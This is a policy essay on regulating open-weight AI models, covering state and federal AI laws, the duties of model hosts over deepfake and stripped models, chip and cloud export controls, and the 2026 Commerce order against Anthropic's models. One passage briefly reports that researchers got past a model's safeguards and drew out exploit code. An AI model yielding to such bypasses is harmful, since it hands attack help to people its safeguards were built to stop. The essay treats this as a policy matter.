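California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open weights, but it gives the state no power to stop a release. A developer can publish a model's weights if it tests the model, describes the dangers honestly and follows its own plan.

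New York has also passed a frontier AI law. A bipartisan draft in Congress, which the law firm Pillsbury reported on in June 2026, would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, possibly including these two.

The federal government reviews models before release, but only if their developers agree. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order bars its own use to create a licensing requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

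This review does not cover open models. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the process, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cites sources who said the government might add open models later. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the rules by 10 September.

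MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which feared a ban on Chinese open models. The federal rules are close to the reverse of what supporters of control before release want, because the government may examine models that their developers can still switch off, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

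The secrecy also shows a risk of giving governments this role. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the rules. A small company cannot prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and its larger competitors may have helped shape the test.

### Power to refuse a release

Several proposals would go further than any of these laws. Harris recommended registering all models above a certain level, blocking those that fail their tests, and revoking the licences of developers who repeatedly break the rules. New open releases would pause until removing a model's safeguards cost nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. No current technique makes removal nearly that expensive, so in practice the pause would be indefinite.

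Harris's registration criteria were also broad. Meeting any one of them would have been enough, such as a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion weights. These thresholds would now cover many university and start-up projects, which shows how quickly a fixed number can go out of date.

California nearly enacted a narrower form of pre-release control. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later SB 53 imposed disclosure duties instead of the prohibition.

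MacCarthy argues that a review is ineffective unless the models that fail it are banned. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel prefer tiers, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In some high-stakes fields, they would make weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

### One willing developer

All of this assumes that holding back one company's model keeps the ability out of circulation. But Özcan and colleagues observe that another company can freely publish a model of the kind that the first considers too dangerous. Suppose ten developers can each build a model with some dangerous skill, and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is

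0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

For a 90% chance that all ten developers hold back, each would need to be about 99% likely to do so. The decision also tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about the risk, even if all ten mean well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

One reply is that ten developers rarely reach the same ability at the same time. When only two have it, the chance that both hold back is 64%, and with three it is 51%. Restraint is most useful early on, and its benefit is delay. For an additive harm such as fraud, each month of delay prevents a month's worth of misuse. A delay may only postpone a single-event harm, however, unless people use the time to prepare, for instance by patching software or screening DNA orders.

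Shared standards help in a different way, by making developers' decisions less independent. If all ten developers follow the same test, and there is an 80% chance that the test rules out release, then the chance that all ten hold back is also 80%, even though no developer has become more cautious on average. If seven follow the common test and three decide for themselves, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8^3, or about 41%, compared with 11% when all ten decide independently. The three outsiders still cause most of the failures. The drawback of a shared test is that if it misses a danger, every developer that relies on it will miss the danger too.

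The outsiders are likely to be in another country. MacCarthy would make American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, and use that as leverage in talks with China. He notes that the two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. That precedent seems rather weak for AI, because neither government gains from scam centres, whereas China's developers have won users around the world by publishing their weights.

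### Small risks that accumulate

A test can also fail when every developer applies it faithfully. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparison with models that were already available, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this baseline keeps shifting, since each release becomes part of what the next one is measured against.

For illustration, suppose a standard allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. If fifteen releases in a row each add the full 5%, the total risk is multiplied by

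1.05^15 ≈ 2.1.

It has more than doubled, although no developer broke the rule. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

A developer can't solve this alone. If it measures its model against a fixed baseline from two years ago, it may have to withhold a model barely more dangerous than what anyone can already download, which would deprive its users of substantial benefits and protect almost nobody. A regulator that oversees many developers could instead limit the total added risk from their releases and tighten the test as they approach that limit. It would need to set the limit before the first few models were released, while each still looked harmless.

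## The case for making hosts and distributors responsible

Control before release comes too late for models that are already public, but most people get those models from a few well-known sites. Some reformers therefore want the law to require those sites to refuse to host the most harmful models, respond to complaints and ban people who keep uploading them.

### Few sites, many users

A regulator could never find everyone who runs a safety-stripped model at home, but it can easily find Hugging Face, which has an office in Brooklyn. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that the company has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, so the regulator would be dealing with an owner that has a great deal to lose.

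*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply of sexual deepfakes from the developers of video models, through the people who adapt those models, to the users. It identifies two bottlenecks, the developers and the sites that distribute the models. These sites have a lot of influence over how easy a model is to get, although the developer decides whether it exists in the first place.

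Removing a model can also prevent more harm than removing an image. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating model marketplaces* that a single image may distress the people who see it, while someone can connect a model to an automated system that keeps producing and spreading such images.

Determined criminals can strip the safeguards from a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), accepts this but sees a difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone. The difference matters most for additive harms such as sexual deepfakes, where casual users do much of the damage.

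### What the law could ask of a host

The most basic duty is to set rules for uploads and check uploads against them. Civitai's record suggests that this can work. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors, which the site prohibited, although the study relied on names and descriptions and could have missed mislabelled models. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Yet the site also had 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Its rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them.

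Hawkins and colleagues would also require anyone who uploads a model of a real person to supply evidence of that person's consent. The host could then reject any such upload that came without evidence, and would not have to guess what each model is for.

Identity and age checks apply to downloads. Hugging Face already lets uploaders make people accept conditions before downloading files, but clicking a button doesn't prove who someone is. A stricter check would require users to show an identity document or have a university or employer vouch for them. The host would have to protect those records, and some legitimate users would stay away, so it makes sense to reserve such checks for the riskiest models.

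Requiring hosts to remove models only after a complaint is less demanding for them. But victims often don't know that a model of them exists, so they can't report it. One woman whose likeness Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers and probably employed nobody to search model sites for her name.

Account bans are a way to act on many models at once. The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 uploaders, so if every uploader had stopped after one model, the site would have had

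34,439 − 2,804 = 31,635

fewer of them, a reduction of 92%. A real ban would achieve less, because the host would have to catch each person's first upload immediately and stop banned users from opening new accounts. A repeat-uploader rule, which suspends people after several violations, is more forgiving of honest mistakes but lets more models through.

A host can also leave a model online but drop it from search results and recommendations. Researchers with the link could still reach it, but casual visitors would be less likely to come across it. This has little effect when users keep their own directory of models elsewhere.

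Payment firms sometimes force a change that no law requires. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors as well as new regulations. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, though users soon copied thousands of them to Hugging Face. Such pressure works on a host that sells credits or subscriptions, but it has little effect on uploaders, most of whom earn almost nothing. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for the celebrity models at roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

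Payment firms are poorly placed to decide what people may publish. They hold no hearings, and they mainly want to protect their own reputation. The models Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. A government that pressured payment firms in private would not have to defend a rule in court.

### From a complaint to the copies

A case from July 2025 shows that when a host waits for notice before removing models, harmful ones can stay online for months. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a model for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. The description of a second model, for making videos of her, referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content involving minors or made without consent,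 but its staff had apparently not found either model.

The first public warning came from 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. More than a week later, the models were still up. Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of every model it had reviewed, and the company's head of communications replied that people should report such content on the site or by email. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of the models. The video model and many similar models that Transformer had not listed were still available, and the most prolific uploaders still had their accounts.

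Copies made the models harder to remove. After Civitai's ban, hundreds of people organised to save the deleted models and upload them to Hugging Face, often under names like "Test model". A separate website listed which page held which model, sometimes with links to several copies. If Hugging Face deleted one of those copies, the others stayed up, and users could still find them through the website.

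404 Media found the copies by comparing that directory with two University of Zurich researchers' list of deleted models. Hugging Face could presumably have asked for the same list. Instead it acted on individual addresses, while the uploaders had software that moved models in batches.

Kamachee and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that models stayed online for nearly five months despite multiple requests. However, Transformer counted the five months from the upload, not from the first complaint. Hugging Face was slow to look for the model, but those it removed came down within weeks of the press reports.

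The same difficulty arises with hacking models. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. A month later Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same maker, this time without the reference to attacks in its name, along with models from other makers that were still advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only the first model. If a host judges models mainly by their labels, makers can change the labels to avoid removal.

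### Four hosts compared

Hugging Face developed its rules partly in response to scandals. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model could stay if its creator added warnings and disabled the features that let people try or deploy it with a click. Staff later decided to block access completely.

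| Host | Main rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Bans sexual content made without consent and models designed for break-ins or malicious code; does not clearly ban stripped models | Removes some models after complaints, but leaves similar ones |
| Civitai | Has banned models of real people since May 2025; also bans photorealistic depictions of minors | Blocks some uploads and has deleted at least 50,000 models of real people |
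| GitHub | Allows security tools with both defensive and criminal uses, but not direct support for unlawful attacks; bans projects designed to make sexual deepfakes | Campaigners complained in 2023 that it hosted deepfake tools; many applications built on stripped models remain |
| Ollama | Allows stripped models in practice | Its registry offers a popular family of them, which users can install with one command |

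Outsiders have studied Ollama's enforcement much less. Gorwa and Veale, Hawkins and colleagues, and Kamachee and colleagues all examine other hosts.

Clearer rules don't guarantee better enforcement, and readers can disagree about what a rule means. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that models of real people probably broke Hugging Face's ban on content published without the consent of those it represents. A few months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade them. In December 2024, before Civitai's ban, these models made up about 4% of the image models that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Hugging Face and 18% on Civitai, although the researchers selected models somewhat differently on the two sites.

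### What intermediary law requires

Lawmakers wrote the main rules for online hosts with posts, pictures and videos in mind. Most of these rules require a host to remove illegal content, but in many places an AI model is not itself illegal. This main gap remains, although it is now a little too strong to say, as Gorwa and Veale did, that model hosts are in a "regulatory vacuum" between the laws on platforms and those on AI.

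The EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to accept notices of illegal content and to explain its removals. A host is generally not liable for what users upload until it knows the content is illegal, and then it must act quickly. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything. Platforms that publish users' uploads must also let people appeal and suspend those who frequently post manifestly illegal content, though small firms are exempt from these two duties.

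The Act's definition of illegal content can include a model file, but only if another law prohibits the file or what people do with it. The AI Omnibus's ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images now gives complainants a firmer legal basis for their complaints. Lawyers may still argue over whether a file of weights counts as a "system" before anyone builds an application around it.

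The heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act, including yearly assessments of systemic risk, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below that threshold, although the law also counts visitors without accounts.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users can encounter what other users upload, and its definition of content includes "data of any description". Model files therefore probably count as content, though this is largely untested. A host must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content swiftly once aware of it. Services that allow pornography must also check users' ages. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

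These duties clearly apply to an illegal sample picture on a model's page, but less clearly to the model itself. Hawkins and colleagues report criticism that the Act regulated the spread of deepfakes but not their creation. The UK and the EU have since taken steps towards banning "nudification" apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

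American law protects hosts more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a site as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It does not block federal criminal cases or copyright claims. To keep its protection from copyright damages, a host must remove infringing material when notified and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

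The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. But the Act covers only the images, not the models that generate them, so a victim can demand the removal of a deepfake while the model that made it may stay online and produce another.

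### When the host also runs the model

Some people use open-weight models without downloading them. On Hugging Face's "Spaces", for instance, visitors can try a model that runs on a remote computer. Other companies run open models for paying customers. In both cases, someone other than the user controls the computer and could screen requests or close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

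Few Spaces had such controls when AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined them for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It asked each of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs and none checked requests, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

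AI Forensics also set up Spaces of its own, without advertising them as sexual tools, and recorded what visitors asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Together these figures imply that

0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 61%

of all requests were of this kind. About 5% of all requests were sexual and concerned a minor. People looking for unfiltered tools may have been unusually likely to find these Spaces, so the figures don't describe Hugging Face's users in general. They do show that whoever runs a Space could see this happening.

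Hugging Face reportedly said that it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had tried. A week after its report, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests whether an application can make such images, and used it to find Spaces that could. Testing applications in advance is much easier than watching every request, so Hugging Face may be able to do that even if it is right that it cannot monitor the whole platform.

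Hassan's letter was a request for information, not an order. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that in France, the children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's reporting service and the media regulator.

Professional attackers sometimes use hosted models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that called an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face. It linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. A group like that could surely have run the model itself, but it used a company that could, in principle, keep records and cut off access. One case doesn't tell us how common this is, but it shows that attackers sometimes go through an intermediary even when a model's weights are open.

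Intermediaries have their own suppliers, who can also refuse business. Civitai once relied on a company called OctoML to generate images for its users on Amazon's servers, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Reporters revealed in December 2023 that OctoML knew some of the images could amount to child sexual abuse material. OctoML introduced new safeguards, then ended the relationship within days, as Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reported.

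### Ambiguous models, cautious hosts and absent ones

Hosts object that they cannot judge millions of models, many of which have both good and bad uses. The objection is reasonable for hacking tools, which also have legitimate users, but a model of a named actress in a folder of pornographic models is much easier to judge.

The host can also prioritize its reviews. Twenty accounts served most downloads of stripped models in Sokhansanj's data, so starting with them would cover much of the traffic. Some cases don't call for removal. If a general image editor will undress people on request, for example, the host could require its operator to add a filter and take the Space offline only if the operator refuses.

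I think over-removal is the more serious worry.

If a host can be fined for leaving a harmful model online but loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless one, it will tend to delete whenever it is unsure. Researchers who study toxic speech or test safeguards would lose models they need, and so would security staff who need help with tasks that commercial models refuse.

Hosts may also favour those who can do them the most harm. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. China was blocking the site at the time. Such decisions would be easier to challenge if hosts published their reasons and allowed appeals, as European law already requires larger platforms to do. Hosts could also keep some disputed models available to vetted researchers.

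Small and foreign hosts are harder to regulate. Some will leave a market rather than comply, as Civitai did when it blocked British visitors in July 2025, citing the Online Safety Act. Others will ignore a regulator that has no power over their staff or money. The regulator can then turn to payment firms, cloud suppliers and internet providers within its reach, but people can still share files directly, without a host.

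According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards unaudited services. Monitored cloud access, with subsidies for those who can't afford it, would in the paper's view keep more of them where oversight is possible. That might appeal to a university laboratory that needs a powerful model, but not to someone who wants a model because its use is unmonitored.

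## The case for control through chips, cloud services and export law

People can share model files without a hosting service, but they need a machine to run them. The largest models need very expensive machines, few companies make the chips inside them, and governments already license trade in those chips. Some people therefore argue that a state that can't control the weights should control the hardware.

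### Why hardware is easier to control than weights

A chip, unlike a file of weights, is a physical object that customs officers can inspect and manufacturers can count. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, a commentary on American AI policy, notes that the US government has had the power to control "emerging" technologies since 2018 but could not intercept code at the border. In October 2022 the government began to require licences for the most powerful chips instead, depending on their speed, destination, user and purpose.

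Hardware controls can also work after a model's release. A person downloads a model once but needs hardware every time they run it, so regulators can use hardware checks to catch someone who obtained the weights before any rule existed. Export law already has licensing officers and penalties, so a legislature would not have to create a new system.

The case depends on how much hardware a model needs, and that varies enormously.

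### What running and altering a model requires

The main requirement is memory. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most capable open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB.

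An 8-billion-weight model compressed in the same way takes up 4 GB, which is 350 times less.

| | 8-billion-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Running at 4 bits per weight | 4 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Running at 16 bits per weight | 16 GB | 5.6 TB |
| Retraining every weight | about 128 GB | about 45 TB |

The last row uses a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per weight. Retraining takes more memory than running because the computer must also store, for each weight, the direction in which to change it and a record of recent changes. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, so a single good graphics card can be enough to alter an 8-billion-weight model.

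The figures for running a model cover only the weights, but an installation also needs memory for the text the model is processing. Kimi K3 has the same number of weights as its successor, K3.1 Pro. The cloud company Hyperstack measured Kimi K3's files at 1,561 GB. It reported that the official minimum was a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, but ran the model on 32 older H100 chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes another user running it on 16 H200 chips, each holding about 103 GB of the weights.

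Few people own hardware like this, but they can rent it. Renting 32 chips from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour, which is $1,536 a day or about $560,000 a year. That price would deter a hobbyist who wants a chatbot that is always on, but not a fraud ring that needs the model for a weekend. The rental company's decision about whom to serve is therefore a more useful barrier than the price.

The 8-billion-parameter model faces no such barrier because it runs on an ordinary laptop, which no government is going to license. This is the most common size among models whose safeguards have been removed, so hardware controls miss a great deal of distributed misuse, including much of the fraud that needs only fluent text. They are better suited to harms that require a frontier model, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or help with a biological weapon.

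Even for frontier models, the hardware barrier has a gap. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token it produces, or about 52 GB at 4 bits. For illustration, suppose a server has no AI chips but has enough ordinary memory for the whole model and can read 500 GB of it per second. It could produce at most

500 ÷ 52 ≈ 10 tokens per second,

which is roughly as fast as a person reads. A company with thousands of customers would find this hopeless, but one patient attacker might not. Such a server is still expensive, though chip rules aimed at AI accelerators would not stop someone from buying it.

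### Checking who rents the chips

Chip controls alone do little to prevent remote use. A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia without importing anything, and so can a criminal anywhere. To close this route, a government can require cloud providers to check who their customers are and who owns them. It can also require reports when a customer trains a very large model, or require providers to get a licence before serving certain customers.

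The American government first tried a reporting requirement. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that might have malicious cyber uses. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* says the rules never got past the proposal stage. The government later revoked the order, which removed the basis for the rules.

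In January 2026, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added customer checks to chip export licences. Certain applicants must show that the data centre receiving the chips will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. They must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.

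The widest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came in November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

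It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

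"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The rule does almost nothing to control distributed misuse. Hyperstack needed 32 H100s to run Kimi K3, so a Chinese company could run 23 copies of that setup in one data centre and remain under the threshold. A fraudster in Ohio or Lagos could rent as many chips as they could pay for, because the rule covers only companies tied to the listed countries. The high threshold makes sense for the rule's intended purpose, which is to stop rival states from training and running advanced models at scale.

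A rule designed for misuse might instead require every cloud provider to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough memory to run a frontier model, wherever the customer lives, and to keep records that police could obtain with a warrant. It would also need to cover companies that run open models and sell the answers, because their customers don't rent chips. On 17 June 2026, Willison found nine providers offering Z.AI's new model through a single marketplace, most at the same low price (*GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026).

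### Export controls on the weights themselves

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides restricting chips worldwide, the rule created a new export category, 4E091, for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the rule had taken full effect, developers would have needed permission to export those weights to many destinations.

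The rule left out models whose weights were public, in keeping with export law, which has long excluded much published information and software. Licensing these models would also be difficult in practice, because a licence applicant has to say who will receive the item, and someone who publishes weights has no list of recipients to submit.

The rule guarded against the theft or transfer of the most valuable secret models, but a company that published an equally dangerous model would not have needed a licence. Supporters could reply that the rule was still worth having, because a stolen frontier model could be more dangerous than any public model.

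Nobody found out how well the rule would work, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not be enforced. The administration did not formally withdraw the rule for another 18 months, and Pillsbury describes companies deciding for themselves how much of it to follow. The November 2026 rule abolished most of the original rule, including category 4E091.

| What the US tried to control | Status in early December 2026 |
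|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licences required since 2022, with five countries added in November 2026 |
| Large training runs by foreign cloud customers | Proposed reporting rules never took effect |
| Remote access for companies tied to China and other listed countries | Licences required above a high threshold since November 2026 |
| Closed weights | Never enforced, and formally abolished in November 2026 |
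| Published weights | Excluded from the 2025 rule |
| Access to two hosted Anthropic models | Restricted on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |

A future government could also try to require export licenses for published weights. Just Security objects that this would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every recipient, and that it would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is hard to answer, since export law covers transfers to foreigners and many people who misuse models are not foreign.

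There may also be a constitutional obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government used export law most forcefully on models whose weights had never left their developer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

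The order arrived three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, but its other models stayed online. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

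Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to phrase requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed none of the unusual hacking ability that made Mythos 5 dangerous. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

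Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its technical reasoning. The models that matched Fable 5 on these tasks included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. If the tests were sound, the order took a tool away from Anthropic's customers, but the ability that prompted the order remained available elsewhere. The government may have been worried about what else the technique could unlock, which would be a better reason for acting.

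The government and Anthropic settled the dispute in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

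Anthropic objected that this order followed no transparent process set out in law, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

Besides issuing the order, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported, and the general release followed about 13 days later. It remains unsettled whether Commerce can treat ordinary access to a hosted model as an export. In 2009 the department advised that providing computing power to a customer, without handing over controlled software or technology, was not an export.

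If Commerce sent the same order to OpenAI about gpt-oss, whose weights are published, American hosts would probably take the files down, but foreign users who already had copies would keep using them. If the model came from Moonshot or Z.AI, there would be no American developer to receive the order.

Z.AI soon gave critics of the order an example. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the company released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the shutdown and advertised it as free of borders. But Willison reports that paying subscribers got the model on 13 June and that the weights did not follow until 16 June. A model of 753 billion weights takes far longer than a day to build, so Z.AI can't have made it in response to the order, though it may well have chosen the date and the slogan with the order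 in mind.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode showed foreign governments and businesses they could lose access to American AI overnight, which pushed them towards open models from China. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from a shift that had already begun. By their figures, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

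### The dispute over Chinese models

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so American debates about controlling open weights quickly turn to China, and much of the argument has little to do with misuse.

One complaint from American developers is that Chinese companies have trained models on the answers of American models without permission, a practice called distillation. According to MacCarthy, who calls a ban "a terrible idea", some administration officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

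Officials have also threatened to use the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. A listing restricts a company's purchases but does not by itself stop people from downloading what it publishes, although a cautious host might remove the files. Commerce listed Z.AI in January 2025, when it was better known as Zhipu, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

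Another complaint is that American companies depend on Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this, which the news site The Record summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work, and it named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

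That alternative exists but is weaker. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo's weights came out only on 1 December, so it is too early to know whether companies will switch.

Two proposals in Congress, Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill and the China FIREWALL Act, would restrict government purchases of Chinese AI models and their derivatives. If derivatives were exempt, a supplier could slightly retrain a Chinese model such as Qwen and rename it. But it is hard to decide which derivatives to cover. Singapore's national model and one published by the city of Rio de Janeiro both build on Qwen. A model may also be a blend of several others, only one of them Chinese, and a supplier may not know which models its own was built from.

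Procurement rules can protect government systems from a model that its buyers don't trust. They have little effect on distributed misuse, because they apply to government purchases and not to people who make sexual deepfakes or write fraudulent emails. Restrictions on distillation have the same weakness. They may protect an American company's investment, but a model trained without distillation can be just as useful to a criminal.

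The misuse question is how much danger another American release would add when a similar Chinese model is already public. In July 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing a single anonymous source, that officials and companies were discussing whether to use the abilities of leading Chinese open models as a reference point for American ones. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* warns against treating this as settled policy. It also points out that a second model with the same dangerous skill can still add risk if it is, for instance, more reliable or easier to use.

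China's government is better placed than the US government to restrain Chinese model releases, because it can give orders to the companies that make them. It has reportedly been reviewing exports of its own. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China already requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The government therefore has much of the regulatory system it would need to hold back a release, although the popularity of Chinese open models gives it a reason not to.

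### Whether cheaper or scattered computing defeats the lever

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models increasingly substitute for computing power. It accepts that export controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models.

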